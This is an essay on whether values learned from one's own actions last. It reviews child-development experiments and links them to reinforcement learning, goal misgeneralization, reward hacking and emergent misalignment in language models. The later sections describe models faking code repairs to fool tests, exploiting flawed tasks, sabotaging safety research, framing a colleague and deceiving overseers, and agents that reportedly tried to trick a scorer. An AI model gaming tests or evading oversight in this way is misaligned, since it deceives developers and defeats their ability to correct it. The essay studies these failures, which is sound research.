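Researchers can randomly assign children to harsh or mild threats from a stranger, though not to harsh or mild parents. Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith did this with 22 children of about four in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (1963). A researcher told each child not to play with a toy the child liked. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the harsh version, he said he would be very angry and take all his own toys away. He then left the room. Each child went through both versions, several weeks apart.

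No child touched the toy under either threat. But after the severe threat, 14 of the 22 children liked it more than before and none liked it less. After the mild threat, only four liked it more and eight liked it less. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* presents this result as children's behavior changing what they think of a toy.

What a child does with a toy is stronger evidence than what he says about it. In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman told elementary school boys not to play with an attractive battery-powered robot. He told some only that playing with it was wrong, and threatened others with his anger as well. He then left them alone with it. About six weeks later, a different researcher let the boys who had resisted play with any of the same toys. Roughly 70% of those Freedman had threatened with his anger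 now played with the robot, compared with roughly 30% of those he had only told it was wrong.

In another version of the experiment, Freedman stayed in the room during the first session, and the severity of the threat made little difference later on. All the boys had heard that playing with the robot was wrong, so hearing it wasn't enough. The mild threat seems to have had a lasting effect only on boys who had resisted the robot while alone with it. This is some of the best evidence that a child's own conduct can strengthen a rule, although the only conduct studied was not playing with a robot.

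In *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973), Mark Lepper tested whether the effect of resisting a forbidden toy would transfer to honesty. Three weeks after resisting the toy, children played a game that they could win only by lying about their score. Those who had resisted under a mild threat cheated less than those who had resisted under a severe one. If the result is reliable, the children given the mild threat had learned something more general than to avoid a toy.

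### Choosing to share, and drawing for a prize

Nadia Chernyak and Tamar Kushnir studied a good act instead of a forbidden one in *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior* (2013). Three- and four-year-olds met a sad puppet. Some could choose between giving the puppet a sticker and keeping it for themselves. Others could choose between giving the sticker and throwing it away, and a third group was told to give it to the puppet. Most children in every group gave the sticker to the puppet. All the children then received several more stickers and met a second sad puppet. Those who had chosen to give away a sticker they could have kept shared more with this puppet than the others did.

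So similar acts had different effects depending on what else the child could have done. The second puppet appeared within minutes, so the experiment is evidence that the effect carries over to a new recipient, but it doesn't test whether the effect lasts.

Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better-known experiment on drawing, reported in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They picked 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate with a ribbon for drawing. A second group received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third received nothing. One to two weeks later, the markers were back in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much free time each child spent drawing.

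| | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected the certificate and got it | 8.6% |
| Got the certificate as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Got nothing | 16.7% |

The children who had drawn for a prize now drew about half as much as the rest. Psychologists call this overjustification, because the child has more reason to draw than she needs and apparently decides that she drew for the prize.

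In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected prizes reduced people's later interest in a task by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Unexpected prizes did not reduce interest. Praise increased interest among college students but had no clear effect on children. Judy Cameron and her colleagues disputed how far this generalizes, since they found that prizes could increase interest in tasks people had found dull. The dispute matters for values because it isn't obvious whether a four-year-old finds sharing interesting, like drawing, or dull, like tidying up. In one study of helping, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) found that 20-month-olds who had received a toy each time they helped an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing.

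### Why a weaker threat might last longer

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers one explanation. People feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with each other, and they try to remove the conflict. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, Festinger defined the size of the discomfort as the proportion of conflicting thoughts to supporting ones, with important thoughts counting for more. As a ratio, this is

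> dissonance = weight of the thoughts that conflict with what I did / weight of the thoughts that support it

Suppose a boy's desire to play with the robot has a weight of 4. If he thinks a man will be furious if he touches it, that thought might have a weight of 8, so the dissonance from holding back is 4/8 = 0.5. If he thinks the man will be only a little annoyed, the weight might be 2, so the dissonance is 4/2 = 2. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the mildly threatened boy has more need of another reason for holding back. He can find one by deciding that the robot is boring or that he is a boy who does as he should.

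Daryl Bem proposed a simpler explanation, called self-perception, which doesn't assume that the boy feels any discomfort. The boy observes his own behavior much as an outsider would. He sees that he left the robot alone although nobody was making him, and concludes that he doesn't want it much.

Both explanations give a special role to the learner's own actions, since people don't need to justify or interpret what they didn't do. Both also require the learner to feel free. In a well-known early experiment described in FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, people changed their attitudes more when paid a little to contradict their own views than when paid a lot. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967) found in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* that this happened only when people felt free to refuse. When they didn't, larger payments changed attitudes more, as reinforcement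 theory would predict.

A much larger experiment has since cast doubt on the role of choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) reports results from 39 laboratories and nearly 4,900 adults. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told they were free to refuse, some wrote one without being told this, and the rest wrote about something neutral. If the theory is right, the first group should have changed their minds the most. "We did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change," Vaidis told the Association for Psychological Science (*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*).

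However, the abstract of *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) reports that people who had argued against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from those who had written a neutral essay. The result was similar across laboratories and ways of measuring attitudes. So writing the essay may have changed people's views whether or not they felt free. But they also had to think of arguments for the essay and may have found them convincing, in which case reading another person's essay might have had the same effect.

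The 2024 experiment weakens the theory that made Freedman's result plausible, but it tested adults writing essays, so it doesn't show that his result was wrong. His study was also small, with about 20 boys in each main group. The overjustification effect rests on many more experiments. I would be inclined to trust it most of these findings, but giving children a prize for drawing is also the least like teaching them a moral rule.

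### Example and instruction

Children also become more generous by watching other people give. James Bryan and Nancy Walbek tested this in *Preaching and Practicing Generosity* (1970). Elementary-school children watched an adult play a bowling game and win gift certificates. The adult either gave some to charity or kept them all, and praised giving, praised keeping one's winnings, or praised neither. When the children then played alone, the adult's actions affected how much they gave, but the adult's words made little difference. Children who had watched an adult praise giving but keep everything kept their own winnings.

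In *Generosity in Children* (1975), J. Philippe Rushton reported a similar experiment with 140 children aged 7 to 11, whom he tested again two months later. Children who had watched a generous adult still gave more than those who had watched a selfish one. What children learn by watching someone else can therefore last at least as long as what they learned about the robot in Freedman's experiment.

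But Rushton's experiment doesn't fully separate watching from acting. Most of the children who saw a generous adult also gave something themselves that same day. By the second test, they had seen a generous act and performed one, so either could have kept them generous. A cleaner experiment would have half the children watch the adult and go home without playing, and then test everyone two months later.

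In *Attribution, Reinforcement, and Altruism* (1980), Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tested two remarks an adult might make after a child has been generous. They got children to give away some of their winnings from a game, then told some that they must be the kind of person who likes to help others, and told others that giving was a nice thing to do. Both remarks led eight-year-olds to give more when they played the same game alone. But those who had been told they were helpful people were also more likely to help in different ways later, for example by making things for children in the hospital. Ten-year-olds responded about equally well to both remarks, and neither remark had much effect on five-year-olds.

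For eight-year-olds, the effect of describing the child carried over to new situations better than the effect of praising the act, even though praise is the more obvious reward. The description still depended on the child's own behavior, since it would have made little sense to tell a child who had given nothing that she was generous. Such descriptions may also make failure more discouraging. Emily Foster-Hanson and her colleagues found that young children who had been asked to "be helpers", and then failed at helping, became less willing to help than children who had been asked "to help". A child who thinks of herself as a helper may take a failure, such as spilling a cup, as evidence that she isn't one.

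### The trouble for simple reinforcement

These experiments are difficult to explain if reward and punishment only strengthen or weaken whatever came before them. The children who expected a certificate and those who got one by surprise did the same thing and received the same reward. An update that depends only on the action and its score would affect both groups the same way, but the children who expected the certificate later drew half as much as the others. The groups differed in what the children thought they were drawing for. Inoculation prompting is a parallel case, in which a developer tells a model during training that a bad behavior is allowed, so that the behavior generalizes less.

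The forbidden toy poses a different problem. Nobody punished any of the boys who resisted, so they had no bad outcome to learn from. Reinforcement could still explain what the severely threatened boys did, but not the mildly threatened ones. The severely threatened boys may have learned to expect trouble for touching the robot while that man was in charge. When a different researcher came and forbade nothing, they would no longer have expected trouble, so most of them played, as a good RL agent would. The same reasoning predicts that the mildly threatened boys would play too, but most of them didn't, so something else was holding them back.

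A threat can also be too weak. If a boy ignores it and plays with the robot, he has no restraint to explain to himself, and he may conclude that he is someone who does what he likes. The effect therefore needs a threat just strong enough to produce the behavior. In RL, the behavior also has to occur first, but a larger reward for it doesn't usually make it less likely to last.

These findings are consistent with the idea that children learn values from their own actions, since the child's own act was essential in most of these studies. They also suggest that the strength of the consequence poorly predicts how long the value will last, and that the child's interpretation of why she acted matters at least as much.

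### Praise as a message

Adults may not intend their rewards and punishments to work as reinforcement. Suppose a father scolds his daughter mildly whenever she grabs a truck and praises her warmly whenever she gives one back. Say the scolding is worth −0.5 to her and the praise +1. She gains 0.5 each time she grabs a truck and returns it, so if she only wants a high total, she should keep grabbing trucks and giving them back. Ho, Cushman and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A father who thought of his daughter as a reward-maximizer would take care to avoid it.

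The alternative is that she treats his feedback as evidence about what he wants. Write π* for the behavior the father has in mind. The learner in Ho and colleagues' model works out how likely each candidate is, given the feedback so far:

> P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × the product, over all her actions, of P(feedback | situation, action, π*)

Suppose she starts out thinking two possibilities are equally likely. Either he wants her to leave trucks alone and return any she has taken, or he enjoys the game of grabbing and returning them. She expects him to praise correct actions and scold incorrect ones 90% of the time. If the first possibility is true, the chance that he would scold the grab and praise the return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the second is true, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because he would have only a 10% chance of scolding a grab he wanted. One round of this feedback therefore makes her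 90% sure that he wants her to leave trucks alone.

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They asked 39 adults to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into a garden. Each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The participants also judged which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would enjoy overall.

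Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would leave the dog better off for repeating at least one loop, judging by their own account or by whether their feedback was positive or negative. One such loop, along part of the path, through the garden and back to the start, earned the dog an average of 1.20 points on a scale where the best treat was worth 1 and the shock −1. The results were much the same in a second experiment with 80 people, whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, or only praise and scolding.

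About 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication theory predicts. Another 16 mostly rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. Ho and colleagues hadn't predicted this second strategy. It would also fail to teach a reward-maximizing dog to go home, but these participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first.

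The experiments show how adults teach, but they don't prove that children learn by reading adults' intentions. If they do, that would help explain why a severe threat can teach less than a mild one, since children mostly learn from a threat's severity how angry the adult will be. The idea also fits Grusec and Goodnow's two steps, because a child has to understand and accept a message but only has to feel a reinforcer.

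Evaluative feedback can also work as instruction, which complicates the distinction between the two. When a father says "Good girl," he is evaluating his daughter, but if she uses the praise to infer what he wants, it works as an instruction. She can also learn from a friend's crying, even though the friend isn't trying to teach her anything.

### A simulated child whose caregiver leaves

If a child can work out what her parents approve of, she could use that knowledge to judge her own behavior when they are away. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated this idea in *Value Internalization*. A learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward. While a simulated caregiver is present, it gains 0.4 points each time it reaches the green square.

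Suppose the green square is five steps away. With the caregiver present, going there earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 points. Without the caregiver, going there loses 0.225 points, so the learner does better by staying where it is. An ordinary RL agent became good at finding the green square, but after the caregiver left halfway through training, it soon learned to stop going there.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second neural network that predicts the caregiver's approval from the situation and the action. This network trains on the approval the learner receives while the caregiver is present. The learner's total reward is

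> U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

R_e is the cost of moving, R_s is the caregiver's approval and R_i is the predicted approval. P is 1 when the caregiver is there and 0 when she is not, so the learner switches from real to predicted approval as soon as she leaves. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

Predicted approval also helped with harder grids. The learner first practiced on grids with one obstacle, then trained without the caregiver on grids with five. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and its average score did not differ significantly from that of a learner still receiving real approval, though with only ten runs of each, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that approval may generalize more easily than behavior because the network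 only has to recognize a good move, while the policy has to plan a whole route. This resembles the argument that judging a summary is easier than writing one.

In another version, the learner earned approval when a second player reached the green square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of that player's way. The learner kept doing this after the caregiver left, whereas an ordinary RL agent stopped. This is the closest the simulation comes to a value such as helpfulness.

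The method failed when the learner had too little experience of approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the prediction network on a twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver. Predicted approval kept going up, but the learner reached the green square less and less often. Instead, it went around loops in the grid that the network mistakenly rated highly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Here the flaw was in the learner's own prediction of what its caregiver would approve of. Similarly, a girl who only half understands why her mother praised her for apologizing might keep grabbing trucks and apologizing each time.

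The learner also can't tell a means from an end. The caregiver in the simulation gives approval only when the second player succeeds, but a human parent might praise the helper as soon as the boulder is out of the way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that their learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal. To avoid this mistake, the learner would have to reason about the caregiver's intentions, as the one in Ho and colleagues' model does.

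The simulation shows that stored approval is enough to keep a behavior going, but it leaves much of the question of robustness open. The prediction network trains only while the caregiver is present, so the value cannot weaken after she leaves. The simulation also has no second caregiver with different standards and nobody who tries to talk the learner out of helping. In principle, the network doesn't depend on the learner's own actions either. It needs examples of actions and the approval they received, and the girl's brother could collect those by watching her get praised and scolded, though he would have fewer examples of the things he himself tends to do.

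### The objection from heredity

Behavior geneticists raise a more general objection, which is that upbringing seems to explain very little about adult personality. Judith Rich Harris and Bryan Caplan have made this argument to a wide audience. Much of the evidence comes from comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that differ between people. In the simplest model, the correlations between the twins are

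> identical twins: h² + c²
> fraternal twins: ½h² + c²

Here h² is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and c² is the share that comes from environmental influences that make children in the same home alike. To get c², double the correlation for fraternal twins and subtract the correlation for identical twins. For example, if identical twins correlate at 0.46 and fraternal twins at 0.23, h² is 0.46 and c² is zero. Studies of adult personality tend to find similar values, with genes accounting for 40% to 50% of the differences and the shared home for almost none.

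This is weaker evidence against learned values than it may seem. Personality traits such as extraversion are not values, and twin studies explain differences between people, so they don't detect lessons that nearly everyone learns. If every parent in a town successfully taught their children not to steal, the children wouldn't differ in this respect, and a twin study would find no effect of upbringing. Also, about half of the differences in personality come from neither genes nor the shared home. That half includes measurement error, but also everything that happens to only one sibling, such as the girl grabbing the truck while her brother sits on the sofa.

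Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepts the findings about parents and also believes that people's goals and preferences develop through RL during their lives. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that these views seem to conflict only because people make two mistaken assumptions.

Byrnes thinks that parents don't fully control a child's rewards, because she learns from an internal, partly inherited reward function, and their praise affects her only if she happens to find it rewarding. Parents also can't see what she is thinking. If she enjoys a defiant thought, the reward is immediate and always for exactly that thought. By his rough illustration, this might happen 3,000 times a day, while her parents praise her a few times a day, sometimes by mistake. She will learn how to get what she wants around her parents, which may be quite different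 from what they want her to learn.

Byrnes disagrees with the other assumption, that people stop learning when they grow up. He thinks adults mostly keep adjusting, though some things do get stuck, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. Adults keep adjusting because they move, change jobs, fall in love and meet new people, and so try new ways of living. They find the ones that suit their own internal rewards, even if their parents had discouraged them, and this exploration can free them from learning traps. One reader of Byrnes's post objected that there are so many possible ways to live that someone who starts in one region of them might not reach the others in a lifetime.

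Byrnes's reply makes RL compatible with the twin studies, but it counts against the claim that learning from one's own actions makes values robust. On his account, a value lasts as long as it keeps being rewarding, so a lesson that depended on a parent's approval will fade once other rewards take over. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, by contrast, keeps seeking its caregiver's approval indefinitely, because its prediction of that approval never changes.

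Studies of religious belief can help compare these two pictures, since parents often try hard to pass on their religion. Twin studies have found that the shared home strongly influences how religious adolescents are, and that this influence shrinks in adulthood while genetic influence grows. For religiousness at least, the evidence fits Byrnes's account better, though in many of these studies the home still has some influence in adulthood.

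## What is learned when the consequences reward the wrong behavior?

A girl may give back a toy truck because her friend is sad or only because she likes praise. Her father sees the same act either way, so he praises her equally.

RL has the same limitation, because its updates depend only on the action and its score. If two dispositions lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same rewards, so the reward doesn't favor either. Learning from one's own actions doesn't solve this, because an agent can practice for a very long time without meeting a situation where the two dispositions lead to different actions.

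### The coin at the end of the level

The standard illustration is an old experiment with a small network that could only play a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

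In another test, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it seems to have learned to go right. But the agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come, and those estimates were highest next to the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The same training had produced two different substitutes for the coin in one agent, moving right in its behavior and being near the wall in its reward estimates.

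Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on. This failure can be hard to see in a score, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

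The substitute goal can also be a means to the real one. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner worried about the same mistake in their simulated child, which could come to value moving boulders for its own sake.

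More varied training helps, and putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer has to know which two things to separate in training. That is easy with a coin and a wall, and harder with honesty and pleasing the person who rates the answers, which go together in most conversations.

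Imitation wouldn't have solved the problem either. A recording of an expert running to a coin at the end of the level is just as ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues note that researchers face a similar difficulty when they try to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. So the girl's brother, watching her give the truck back, can misunderstand why she did it just as easily as she can misunderstand the praise.

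### When the reward itself is wrong

The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels. Reward hacking, in contrast, depends on a flaw in the reward, as when the simulated child circled its grid to collect predicted approval. Suppose a model can repair a program, admit that it failed, or fake a repair. The developer values these outcomes at 1, 0 and −1, but her automatic tests score them 1, 0 and 1. If the model repairs half the programs and admits failure on the rest, its average test score and its average value to her are both 0.5. If it starts faking repairs on the other half, its average test score rises to 1, while its average value to her falls to 0.

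Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write J(π, R) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward R, and R̃ for the imperfect reward used in training. R̃ is unhackable if no change of policy can have both of these effects:

> J(π, R̃) goes up while J(π, R) goes down

They prove that if the agent can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of actions, this holds only when one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Almost every imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs when training on R̃ produces a policy with less true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving. If the honest model is the reference, the faking model is reward hacking,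 because its true reward is 0 and the honest model's is 0.5.

OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later called reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents had spent days trying to trick the test's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This doesn't establish that training caused the attack. The Decoder reported that METR had listed a possible link to particular RL runs among the questions to investigate.

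### From one bad habit to many

A flawed reward will obviously teach the behavior it reinforces. Researchers were more surprised to find that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can change how it behaves in general, which they call emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, using SFT rather than RL. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws the user wasn't warned about. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein note that the model gave misaligned answers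 about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting behavior, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model became more broadly misaligned as training went on, even though the grader gave it only scores and no examples of malice to imitate. The researchers suggest that malice is easy to bring out because the model already has some representation of it from pretraining.

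Further evidence for this comes from inside GPT-4o, where SFT on bad advice strengthened a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening the feature directly made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. After RL, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. On this account, training on bad advice makes the model more likely to act like a kind of character that also behaves badly in other ways.

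With RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. With supervised fine-tuning, earlier safety training made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's initial behavior matters more in on-policy training, where the model learns from its own responses. This makes sense because RL can reinforce only responses the model already gives. Good habits may therefore offer some protection, but the model will repeat its bad habits more often.

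The scorer can go wrong in the same way. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in reward models. A reward model trained on 1,000 pairs of responses carried its preference for harm over to open-ended general questions, while language models trained on the same pairs were much less affected. A model could therefore learn entirely from its own actions and still be scored by a reward model whose values had gone wrong.

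### Learning to exploit flawed tasks

In these experiments, the developers deliberately taught or rewarded bad answers. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used RL to train models on coding tasks that had exploitable flaws. The models that learned to exploit these flaws went on to misbehave in other ways, including cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety research (Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). The models had received hints about the flaws, so they didn't find them entirely by themselves.

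Jose and Stastny ran their own version with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored it on ten measures of misbehavior, including whether it would try to expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Only the models that learned to exploit the tasks became more misaligned. Repairing the flaws in the tasks also prevented the increase in misalignment.

Other studies have found weaker effects. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found low rates of misalignment on every test except the one about framing a colleague (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, though they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Exploiting a reward can clearly lead to other misconduct, but the extent varies a great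 deal between models and tasks.

### The same act with a different meaning

If a model learns from an exploit that it is the kind of system that cheats, a developer might prevent this with inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny told models in the prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The models still learned to exploit the tasks and got the reward, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to exploit them. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

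So a learner who gets the same reward for the same act learns something different when the act's meaning changes. Ho and colleagues' work suggests that children treat praise as a message about what an adult wants. If they do, what they learn from a reward also depends on what they think it means.

A rough calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model's character is malicious. A malicious character exploits a flawed task 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so 5% of the time. After two exploits, the chance that the character is malicious is

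> 0.01 × 0.9² / (0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.05²) = 0.77

If the prompt permits the exploit, a well-meaning character might use it 90% of the time, just as a bad one would. Seeing two exploits then leaves the chance of a bad character at 1%. The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how permission could stop an act from counting as evidence of bad character.

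Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed a simpler mechanism based on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, but often still in capitals. A second 2025 paper with the same main title reports a similar result for training that encouraged playful and brief responses. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model kept most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

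Tan and colleagues think a suitable prompt makes the response less surprising, so training has less need to change the model in general. In SFT, the push toward a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the prompt raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

The content of the prompt also matters on this account. When training a model on insecure code, Tan and colleagues prevented most of the emergent misalignment by telling the model that it was malicious, or that its code often had subtle errors. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors didn't work. These results don't show whether the model makes anything like a judgment about its own character, since a prompt that explains the behavior also makes that behavior more likely.

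Jose and Stastny also tried to change what reward hacking meant to the model before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to exploit the tasks, it became even more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs without them.

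Documents that created a new association could shape what the model learned. After reading that reward hackers tend to judge acts by their consequences, the model judged acts this way more often once it had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that associations already formed in pretraining, such as the one between cheating and malice, are harder to break. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and more documents might have worked better. Still, the model's stated view of an act did not reliably predict what it would learn from performing it.

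### What later training repairs

Developers can also try to correct a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their 44 test questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. The models could then pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

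They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. The model then gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues had similarly found that misalignment still appeared in some contexts after RL from human ratings. Ordinary safety training can therefore restore good behavior in the situations it covers without restoring it everywhere, much as the CoinRun agent performed well until the coin was moved.

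Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the training prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite, though training on the model's own outputs reduced this effect. Golechha and colleagues in the UK found no measurable benefit from inoculation, but they acknowledge that their low misalignment rates and wide error bars make it hard to draw a conclusion.

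### Does it come from training for too long?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is mostly a result of overtraining. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. They also saved the open models at regular intervals during training. On average, models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early could often avoid it.

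By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could be stopped early enough to avoid this and still keep 90% of what it had learned. This isn't surprising, because a model that gives patients dangerous advice is already doing much of what the misalignment test measures. Overtraining may explain how a bad habit spreads to distant subjects, but not misconduct this close to the training task.

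Stopping training early may also hide some misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the copy trained on secure code, but this does not show that the two behaved the same. Under adversarial prompts, one of the large models they had stopped training early behaved much like the fully trained version.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a closer link between how well a model learned its training data and how misaligned it became. In most of their SFT experiments, misalignment grew as the model's error on the training data fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the data equally well. The two findings are compatible, because a model can keep getting better at predicting the exact words of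 its training answers after it has mastered the task.

The overtraining account fits RL less well. In Jose and Stastny's runs, misalignment rose as the models began to exploit the tasks, rather than long after they had mastered the exploits. Once every attempt at a task succeeded, the advantages were close to zero and the model almost stopped learning. In the runs with the synthetic documents, misalignment then stayed level until the end of training. Stopping training after the model has learned the exploit would be too late here, because the broader change happens while it is learning.

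## Do values trained on a model's own outputs hold up better?

A model that learns from its own actions can end up with bad values if its rewards are flawed. The thesis is that if the rewards are fine and the model learns a good value, that value will be more robust than one the model copied. The theory of on-policy training and the experiments on skills lead to predictions about retention and transfer, but not to a clear one about resistance.

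### What to expect

Models forget fewer skills when they train on their own fresh responses, apparently because they stay closer to what they already do. Values should hold up better for the same reason. If a developer trains an honest model to write sales copy, RL should erode its honesty less than SFT on copy that somebody else wrote. Staying close to existing behavior should also preserve bad values, so a model that flatters its users should still flatter them after RL on sales copy.

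The thesis is that a value lasts because of how the model first learned it, whereas this prediction about retention is that it lasts because of how the developer trains the model afterwards. Suppose the girl learned to share by copying her brother, and then goes to a nursery where she works things out for herself. Her sharing should survive fairly well, and the theory gives no obvious reason why it would survive better if she had discovered it herself.

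The prediction for transfer is closer to the thesis. A model that copies a thousand refusals may learn to write "I'm sorry, but I can't" whenever a request resembles its examples. If it instead practices on its own responses, it has to apply the value correctly in its own words and after its own typical mistakes, so the value should carry over to more situations. On-policy training therefore has an advantage over copying phrasing, but not necessarily over training on demonstrations that include the reasons for acting well.

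Resistance is harder to predict. Suppose a developer uses RL with a KL penalty of strength β to make a model refuse dangerous requests, with a reward of r for refusing and 0 for complying. The policy that does best under this objective is the old model with its odds of complying reduced by a fixed factor:

> new odds of complying = old odds of complying / exp(r/β)

If r/β is 3, the odds fall by a factor of about 20. A model that complied with a plain request 1% of the time now complies 0.05% of the time. But if a disguise got the old model to comply 90% of the time, the new one still complies 31% of the time, even if the training fully covered disguised requests. So a model that stays close to its old behavior also keeps some of its old weaknesses. But a model that trains on disguised requests also practices on the lapses those disguises cause. We can't tell from the theory which effect is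 larger, and an attacker can always look for a disguise that the training didn't cover.

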